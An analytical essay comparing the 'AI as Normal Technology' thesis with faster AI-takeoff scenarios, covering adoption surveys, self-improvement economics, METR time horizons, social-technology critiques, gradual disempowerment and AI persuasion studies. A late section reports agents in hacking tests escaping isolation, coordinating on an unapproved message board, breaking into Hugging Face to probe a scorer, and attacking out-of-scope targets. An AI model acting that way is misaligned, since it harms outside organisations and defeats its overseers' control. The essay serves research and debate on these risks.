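The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this objection its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They intend the phrase as a description of AI today, advice about how to treat it, and a prediction about the foreseeable future, which is the part that bears on speed.

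"AI as Normal Technology" divides the route from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion, in the paper's narrower sense, is the process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make use of it. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention) that powers a better legal research tool (innovation), which many law firms then start using (diffusion).

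Narayanan and Kapoor find a limit on speed at every stage. AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. A study of more than a billion citations found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers, so publishing more AI research need not speed up progress.

Innovation is slow wherever mistakes do serious harm. In a few hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data that improved the cars further, but it took them over two decades because they couldn't let cars that drove badly learn on public roads. Organisations also rely on tacit knowledge, as bomb laboratories did, and developers may have to learn it afresh in each sector.

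People take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The largest gains may not come until organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, as factories did around electricity.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), applies the thesis to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a model that has made itself much cleverer still has to wait for patients to respond in a drug trial. Narayanan and Kapoor add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The footnote is useful to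 AI safety researchers because it means both sides agree that evidence would matter for step 2.

### The route through the laboratory

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in the same month as the original essay, describes a much faster route. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, defended it on the group's behalf in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He says most of the story depends on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military.

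The laboratories adopt their new models first because they are expert users, face little regulation, and have no customers to persuade. Better models speed up their research, which produces better models, until the laboratories have systems far more capable than people. They can then use those systems on the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which the decisive progress happens in relative isolation inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that each advance depends on feedback from people using the last one.

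Alexander also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. He argues that the two decades they took can't be a natural speed limit on learning, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He thinks the delay reflects how much data the cars needed, and he sees no reason why future systems should need as much. Teenagers have had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, but a future system might also start with similar preparation. His argument is a good reply to claims about limits on how fast a system learns, but it does little to answer claims about limits unrelated to learning, such as the length of a drug trial or a planning dispute.

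The two sides disagree less than they appear to about whether change will be sudden. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger role in AI research, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no jump, but points out that continuous change can still be very fast. Historians should therefore ask both sides how fast they expect the change to be.

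Their disagreement over who sets the pace of adoption matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor point to cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, which often still use simple statistical methods to make decisions about people. Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Each side could be right about a different outcome. Slow firms hold down national productivity because it depends on what most firms do, but loss of control could begin with one reckless organisation even if all the others were careful.

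The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents happened during a test of their hacking skills, and no customer had to adopt anything first. This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. They could reply that giving agents a way to reach the internet already counts as deployment. That is a reasonable use of the word, but deployment in this sense can happen before a product exists, in which case the slow stages of adoption give society no time to prepare.

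Alexander is less certain about dates than the title *AI 2027* suggests. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities but have said they expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025.

### How fast is AI spreading already?

The two camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. Alexander says AI is apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever, while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that its spread is unusually fast, though both sides often draw on the same kinds of survey.

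In medicine, for example, Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this matches what he sees among his colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. The surveys evidently measured different things, and a historian would want to read both questionnaires before relying on either result. All these figures are now at least a year old.

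Alexander also cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and another in which 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. It seems unlikely that so many people would keep using a tool that didn't help them, but these figures don't show what they used it for or whether anyone acted on the answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but its effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Their best example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

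What happened next in that example is less favourable to them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made ChatGPT choose automatically between quick and thinking models, and by their own account use of thinking models rose dramatically. This supports their view that products matter as much as capabilities, but it also shows that one software update could remove a barrier that had lasted most of a year, because users no longer had to learn anything.

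Historians and social scientists of technology at first dismissed the feeling that AI is arriving so fast as a bias, since people always find the current change bigger than the ones they have lived through. They now think the feeling has a real cause. In the 1990s, most people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and in the meantime they tried it at work or at a friend's house. With AI, people have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it, and they mostly decide not to.

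### Can AI research feed itself?

The route through the laboratory depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research. People who say that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean different things. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill report in a note for METR (2026) that some writers use the term whenever AI's abilities help to improve AI, others only when this feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI improves itself without human help. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) treats the last, "full" kind as a future possibility and warns that it might increase the risk of people losing control.

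Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask a narrower question. If nobody added any more researchers or computer chips, would AI progress still keep speeding up? They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In the simplest version of their model, it happens if three numbers multiply to more than one:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

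The first number, the return to research, is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third of the computing power to reach the same result. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The third number, which links efficient algorithms to capable models, is about 6.5 if capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The middle number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

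Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required a roughly ninefold gain. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

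The 9% figure may be too high. Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It measures people's productivity at their own tasks, whereas research also needs computing power for experiments. But 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, including one of tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already exceed it. If the figure is 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. In the METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their result is good evidence against the claim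 that a runaway has certainly begun, but it is little help in predicting whether one will begin in 2028.

Even a real acceleration might stop early. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them a hundredfold. The total falls by only about half, and further cuts to that step hardly help. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can't run off towards infinity unless the time needed to go round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, and companies need time to run experiments and train models.

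An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI may improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but more slowly at the messy work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They also mention political obstacles. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point about external bottlenecks, since data centres would still need planning permission even if a model's code improved.

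Step 2 is still defensible as originally worded, with "may". There is too much evidence of feedback for a historian to call it imaginary, but not enough for a researcher to claim that AI *will* improve itself without limit.

### Two measurements of the same year

Two data series from 2026 show how people can look at the same year and reach opposite conclusions about the speed of change. The first is METR's 50% time horizon. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take those people 12 hours, but it can't necessarily work unattended for 12 hours.

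METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a chart updated as new models appear, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a time horizon of about 12 hours. Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. Growing from 12 hours to a working month, about 160 hours, would take about 3.7 doublings. At that rate, a model would reach a one-month horizon around May 2027, about 15 months after Opus 4.6's release.

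The second series is the share of American firms that say they use AI. It rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question in a Census Bureau survey, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share keeps rising at that rate, half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in another 56 months.

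New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few non-users remain. On the standard version, the logistic curve, the odds of using the technology grow by a constant percentage in each period. Use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, so the odds rose by about 28%, from 18:82 to 22:78. At that rate, use would reach 50% about 40 months later.

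A time horizon that doubles every four months quadruples in eight, while the share of firms using AI rose by only about a fifth of its starting value over the same length of time. An AI safety researcher who says capability is growing explosively and a historian who says adoption is slow can therefore both be right. If the 22% figure dates from the middle of 2026, both adoption curves would put the share at only 27% or 28% in May 2027, when the time horizon is projected to reach a working month.

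The time-horizon forecast depends heavily on the doubling time but barely on the starting value. If the starting value of 12 hours were 25% too high, the date would move by less than six weeks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The first implies a wait of about 11 months, and the second about two years.

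METR also warns that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The forecast of 160 hours is ten times that limit, so unless METR builds a harder set of tasks, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast came true. A researcher who shows the line to historians should mark where measurement ends and extrapolation begins.

The adoption forecast is much more sensitive to small errors in the survey. If the real rise was three points instead of four, the straight line reaches 50% in 75 months, not 56. The logistic forecast also assumes that every firm will use AI eventually. If only 60% of firms ever do, the same two readings put 50% adoption about 57 months away.

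The survey has another limitation, which weakens the historian's case. It counts a firm once, whether one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot or AI agents write most of its software. A firm could increase its use a hundredfold without changing the percentage. But frequent use doesn't guarantee benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

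A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor call the comparison misleading because social networks grow slowly at first, when there are few other users to connect with, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later, which they take as a sign that it had already reached the people who were curious about it. But its growth picked up again, and in October 2025 Sam Altman told OpenAI's developer conference that 800 million people were using it every week. Individuals have taken up chatbots very quickly by any standard, even if most of their employers have yet to find a use that affects their financial results.

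### Ordinary adoption and the word "normal"

Vinsel, the historian who coined "criti-hype", addressed the question at a meeting of the Society for US Intellectual History in November 2026. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the published version of his remarks, he says that the adoption of generative AI has so far been "totally normal, and boring even".

He draws on several generations of sociologists to describe how people normally adopt a new tool. Information about it spreads, often with a good deal of hype, which at least encourages people to experiment. A few early adopters show what the tool can do. Others try it, but they eventually trust their own experience more than the hype and stop using the tool if it proves useless. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to use.

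Vinsel says that historians now *know* AI tools are useful for historical research, and he names colleagues who have shown it. His claim is only about how use spreads, not whether the tools work, and the survey of firms is consistent with it.

His account applies least well to the starting point of *AI 2027*. An AI company that uses its own model for research doesn't need an early adopter's example to follow, and it can judge the result within days. Vinsel says he has little interest in the ideas of Silicon Valley's leaders and prefers to study what happens in ordinary organisations. That makes sense for someone who studies adoption, but it means his remarks can't settle whether step 2 is true.

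He also mentions that some people choose a tool because it helps them, while others use it because a manager told them to. Surveys tend to miss this difference. Use required by a manager is weak evidence that the tool is any good, so surveys that recorded who made the decision would be more useful to both sides.

Audrey Watters, who writes about the history of education technology, objects to the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier written a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and asks what changed. She denies that AI now works as advertised, and suggests that people may have become used to the deception. She also rejects warnings about superintelligence because, she says, they exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she thinks "normal" belongs to a story in which science and technology always move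 towards progress and people can only adjust.

She supports this with David Noble's *Forces of Production*, a history of industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers were never neutral, though they claimed to serve only progress. They needed the support of owners and government agencies to practise their profession, so they learned to anticipate what those in power wanted.

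Watters's reading of Narayanan and Kapoor is partly unfair, as she half admits. They explicitly reject technological determinism, and in their guide they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. But their vocabulary gives her criticism some support. They write about "barriers" to diffusion and reforms that might remove them, which makes non-use sound like a delay. A school that tries an AI tutor and gives it up may have made a good decision, but an adoption chart would show the school as falling behind. AI safety researchers use the same vocabulary, and would do well to treat decisions not to use AI as outcomes rather than delays.

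The word "normal" also has critics on the other side. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe future AI systems that chief executives could consult like oracles and trust with most major company decisions. The poster doesn't consider this normal. Such reliance also bears on step 4, because people who gradually hand over their decisions may find it hard to take them back, even if the change takes thirty years. Slow diffusion gives a society more chances to notice and object, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

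### Stating a claim about speed

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests feedback loops could speed up societal change "by 10 or even 100 times". A historian can't test this claim. Societal change has no unit, so nobody could tell whether it had sped up tenfold, and "could" allows for any result.

A researcher should first decide which stage a claim is about. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan pairs each stage with its own kind of evidence, and AI safety researchers can use the same scheme. The claims below are examples, and a researcher would need to defend their thresholds.

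| Stage | Evidence | A claim that could turn out false |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | By the end of 2027, a model will complete half of a set of 160-hour tasks that METR considers reliable at that length |
| Innovation | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a tool | By the end of 2027, a randomised trial will find that AI researchers finish projects at least twice as fast with AI as without it |
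| Adoption | Surveys | By the end of 2028, half of American firms will report using AI on the present Census question |
| Diffusion | Economic indicators | American output per hour will grow by more than 3% a year on average from 2027 to 2029 |

To claim acceleration, the researcher also has to forecast more adoption than the existing trend would produce. If the 22% dates from mid-2026, adoption would reach 37% by the end of 2028 on the straight line and 42% on the logistic curve. A forecast of 40% would therefore be consistent with the existing trend, while a forecast of 50% would need a reason to expect faster growth. The researcher should write down the trend, his own forecast and the date before the results come in.

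He should also avoid treating evidence for one row as evidence for the next. Success on a benchmark doesn't show that firms will use the model; that claim needs its own evidence. Likewise, the historian can't use slow adoption among firms to show that research inside the laboratories isn't speeding up. She needs the laboratories' own records for that. Cunningham and colleagues have listed what companies could feasibly publish, including how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Historians who have worked in company archives would be useful allies in asking for this information.

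Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns effects and not capabilities. They also admit that many readers find the thesis almost a tautology. They too should therefore name an effect that would change their own minds, such as a rate of productivity growth or a share of working hours by a certain year.

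For loss of control, the most useful forecast may compare the date a company starts using a new model internally with the date outside testing ends. The researcher might predict that in 2027 most of the leading companies will let new models act on their internal systems before any outside evaluator has finished testing them. Anyone could check this if the companies published both dates. If the prediction proved false, the researcher would have less reason to say that safeguards are arriving too late.

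## Whether AI is a tool, an institution or an agent

A slow change can still be a change in kind. Farming took thousands of years to spread, yet foragers had nothing like the cities and states that eventually followed it in some places. A historian who shows that AI is spreading at an ordinary pace has answered the claim that it will bring change much faster than past technological transitions did, but not the claim that it will bring a kind of change those transitions did not contain.

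The AI safety argument depends on AI differing in kind from earlier technologies such as the loom and the dynamo. In steps 3 and 4, AI systems act autonomously on goals that their developers can't fully specify or check, and could gain influence that people can't take back. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this argument because they regard AI as a tool. Another group of scholars also denies that today's models are agents, but compares them with institutions, which are much harder to switch off than tools.

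### Models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They use "social technology" to mean a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. They think someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

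Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main concept is the coarse-graining, a simplified representation of something complex that is meant to keep its important features. Large societies can't work without coarse-grainings, because nobody can keep track of millions of people and transactions in full detail. A buyer can learn what she needs to know about a product from its price, without knowing how anyone made it, and an official can use a census category in a similar way.

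Their best example, taken from the historian William Cronon, is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. Distant buyers couldn't inspect every load, so the trade sorted grain into a few broad grades. Suppose, with made-up figures, that wheat counts as grade 1 if at least 95% of its kernels are sound and as grade 2 if at least 90% are. Grade 1 sells for $1.00 a bushel and grade 2 for $0.90. One farmer delivers 1,000 bushels that are 99% sound, another delivers 1,000 that are 91% sound, and the owner of the grain elevator pays them $1,900 in total. He then mixes the two loads into 2,000 bushels that are 95% sound and sells them all as grade 1 for $2,000.

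The grades made a national market possible by discarding nearly everything about a particular load of wheat, including the four percentage points by which the first farmer beat the standard. Farrell and Shalizi call such a representation "lossy" and connect the loss with power, since elevator owners could profit from the missing detail and farmers couldn't. Farmers felt robbed, but they had trouble mobilising against the system because it looked technical and its unfairness was hard to explain.

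On this account, a language model is a coarse-grained summary of a very large body of text. Developers train it to perform well on average, so it performs worse on rare cases and may give no sign that it has met one. An official who uses a model to summarise public comments will probably learn what most people complained about, but may miss the one letter that reports a problem nobody else had noticed. The letter's writer is then in much the same position as the farmer with the good wheat.

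This view describes a lot of what people now do with AI, and it covers harms that an argument about rogue machines would leave out. Farrell and Shalizi also give an example of the damage the other view can do. Shortly after Donald Trump's second election victory, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to shrink the federal government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

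### The charge of a category error

Farrell and Shalizi say that thinking of large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a "category error", meaning a mistake about what kind of thing they are. In support, Farrell and colleagues say that a language model estimates which words are likely to follow which and generates text accordingly, with no conception of truth or falsity. They say that making such a model larger won't turn it into an agent. People see agents in it anyway, because they have always used characters in stories to pass on information, and they already talk about companies and states as if they were people.

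Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* adds a Marxist explanation. It argues that people under capitalism tend to mistake relations among themselves for powers that belong to things, and that the superintelligent machine is an extreme case of this mistake. In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and three of them kept people involved, for example by connecting them more closely with computers. Only the route through machines alone became famous. Why it did is a good historical question, but answering it wouldn't show that the idea is wrong.

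The *Science* article is more cautious about the future than the phrase "category error" suggests. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle build its own picture of the world, revise it and form new goals, as people do, but they say existing systems are very far from this. They also distinguish large models from "more agentive systems". The charge of a category error therefore applies mostly to the language model itself, which developers now put inside programs that let it run commands, read the results and try again for hours. Farrell and colleagues' comparison of language models with library catalogues is reasonable for a trained model that answers questions. It is less convincing for the program built around the model, because a catalogue does not act on its own entries.

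Step 3 also requires a weaker kind of agency than the critics assume. For this argument, a system can count as an agent if it chooses actions according to what it observes and keeps producing a certain kind of result when circumstances change. An opponent will predict a chess program's moves better by asking which ones lead to victory than by studying its code, even though the program, as far as anyone knows, doesn't want to win. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and an observer can look for it by putting an obstacle in the system's way and seeing whether the system goes round it.

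The critics attribute something similar to markets and bureaucracies. Farrell's newsletter essay *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes a 2010 piece in which Shalizi said they have an "implacable drive" to expand. Shalizi chose "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" sounded too human. An AI safety researcher could use the same word, since step 3 requires only drives of this kind.

Farrell and Shalizi's better objection concerns coherence. Developers use optimisation to train a language model, but the finished model doesn't necessarily optimise anything. They cite research by Hägele and colleagues, who found that models tend to become less coherent, or "hot messes", the longer they reason. If that holds generally, AI failures should be erratic and brief, like industrial accidents, rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Some models can finish software tasks lasting many hours,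 which is evidence against the strongest form of this claim, because a model that only grew more confused would rarely finish them. But finishing an assigned task doesn't show that a model would keep pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

### A Singularity two centuries old

Vinge used "Singularity" for a sudden transition, perhaps within hours, to a world where machines have surpassed people and the old rules no longer apply. Farrell and Shalizi reply that the Singularity began about two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi argued in 2010 that the nineteenth century already had all the features of a Singularity: unpredictable technological growth, bewildering changes to daily life, the collapse of old limits of distance and time, and vast systems of control indifferent to individuals. Shalizi thought it was over by the end of 1918. Farrell drops the end date and describes a "Slow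 Singularity" that is still under way, with AI as its latest stage.

Researchers who speak as if nobody had ever lived through a change as large as the one AI might bring should take the comparison with the Industrial Revolution seriously. A child born in an English village in 1780 could have lived to see railways, telegraphs and factory towns. But people who make this comparison also concede a good deal to AI safety. If the Industrial Revolution was a break in kind that took generations, AI could be another even if people adopt it slowly.

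Farrell and colleagues draw a hopeful lesson from the same history. Societies eventually built institutions that tempered the harm, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. These institutions came after the technologies they governed, and only because people fought for them. The history therefore supports correcting harms after they occur, as long as the people who suffer them keep enough power to force the correction.

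People had power over earlier systems partly because those systems needed people to run them. A bureaucracy or a factory stopped if its clerks or workers stayed at home. Whether AI is a further stage in the history of such systems or a break from it may depend on whether they still need people.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states may not continue to serve human interests as well as they do now, which is imperfectly but far better than they might. They say these systems serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people's work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need employees, whose wages then pay for what firms sell. In the United States, labour receives about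 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it.

If AI can do most of this work better or more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human analysts and soldiers falls behind its rivals. This is the competition mechanism applied to the use of AI, and it doesn't require anyone to plan the result. As the need for people falls, so does the pressure on institutions to look after them. Votes and boycotts also lose force, because people have less income to withhold and less work to refuse.

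Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and so can give less attention to their citizens. They also point out that even dictators have needed soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. An automated security force wouldn't refuse, and it could detect protests before they grew.

In this account, every AI system may do exactly what its operator asks, so the argument reaches step 4 while hardly using step 3. A historian who dismisses all talk of machines with goals still has to answer this argument, which uses her own colleagues' ideas about bureaucracies, markets and states. Farrell and Shalizi already accept that institutions can do enormous harm without anyone intending it. They recall that in Maoist China, inflated harvest statistics led the central authorities to take grain as surplus when there was no surplus,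 and more than 30 million people starved.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using a healthy institution to restrain an unhealthy one often moves the problem elsewhere. For example, a government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but its citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

The oil comparison is weaker than it looks. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry. Defenders of the theory can fairly answer that Norwegians still run the ministries, the army and most of the economy, so oil never replaced them as AI might. But this means no country has yet gone through what the theory describes, and the evidence for it is mostly analogy.

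Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the recent strikes by writers over AI. He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. Europe's tradition of social protection, for example, might absorb job losses that would cause upheaval elsewhere.

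Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect it to become harder as AI spreads. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so resistance depends on people organising while they are still needed. Jedlička's examples suggest that people do start early. The examples give less reason to expect success, since the textile machines stayed. He also expects a bloc of workers and investors who depend on the AI industry to oppose the resistance.

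The word "irreversible" needs the most defence. Governments have disenfranchised whole populations before, and later governments have restored the vote, usually because the excluded could cause serious problems for a government that ignored them. Researchers who use this argument should say which source of leverage they expect people to lose, and roughly when. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. If both rose for years in a country whose citizens kept their influence over policy, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

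### When agents acted on outside systems

In 2026 critics and advocates got some better evidence about step 3. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

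Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where three of the company's models broke into real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

The agent-centred reading starts from the fact that OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. It had given them a test, and they went outside the test to look for information about the scoring. This resembles reward hacking, one of the engineering problems behind step 3. The scale also counts against the "hot mess" account, because hundreds of agents worked on the same unauthorised project for up to three days. However, agreement among 700 agents is less remarkable than agreement among 700 people would be, because agents from one company probably share much of their training.

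A sociologist who studies accidents would instead emphasize OpenAI's decisions and failures. OpenAI chose to test and score systems on hacking ability, and the barriers it put around them failed. Tens of thousands of messages passed without anyone stopping the exchange. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. The sociologist would ask who approved the set-up, who was watching, and whether a release schedule discouraged them from looking harder. She might add that "the agents went rogue" is a convenient explanation for a company, because it shifts blame from managers to a machine. The word "misconfigured" in Anthropic's case supports her view, because it describes a mistake in the set-up.

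Both readings of the July incident can be true, and the incident alone can't show how much each explains. It is more informative to compare different models under the same testers. The UK's AI Security Institute did this, as The Next Web describes in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In a fully simulated environment, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. If the conditions were otherwise alike, the organisation running the test can't explain this more than fourfold difference.

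But the institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. How often such behaviour reaches anyone outside depends on those safeguards and the people who maintain them, and these are what the sociologist studies. She would want the opposite comparison, of one model under several companies' arrangements.

These incidents support step 3 much better than step 4. The agents did real damage before OpenAI knew about them, but once it knew, it could contain them and pause some of its work. People could still take back any influence the agents had acquired. A researcher speaking to historians might therefore state step 3 without saying what the agents wanted: "AI agents have already pursued, over many steps, results that nobody asked for, and their developers did not notice in time."

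### Can AI out-persuade people?

Influence in step 4 could come from persuading people as well as from breaking into computers. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think people already perform close to the limit in both, because so much of the outcome depends on chance. The prediction supports their wider argument that controlling AI is a far more tractable problem if AI isn't much more capable than people who use AI.

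*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics they expected to argue best and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

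| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters who returned after coaching | About 8 further hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

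The coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

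This is strong evidence that AI can beat skilled people at changing opinions on policy in a text conversation. It doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people can change their minds about a policy without giving anything up. The fourth experiment comes closer because it involved real money. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of evidence in 2025, when they discussed a test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. They said that people often donate voluntarily, so a donation doesn't show that anyone acted against their interests.

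They raised that objection before the result, so they can't be accused of changing their standard afterward. Their explanation has held up less well than their prediction. They wrote that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but it seems to account for the whole difference in these conversations. They did acknowledge that their prediction might need some allowance for people's limited patience, but didn't say how much.

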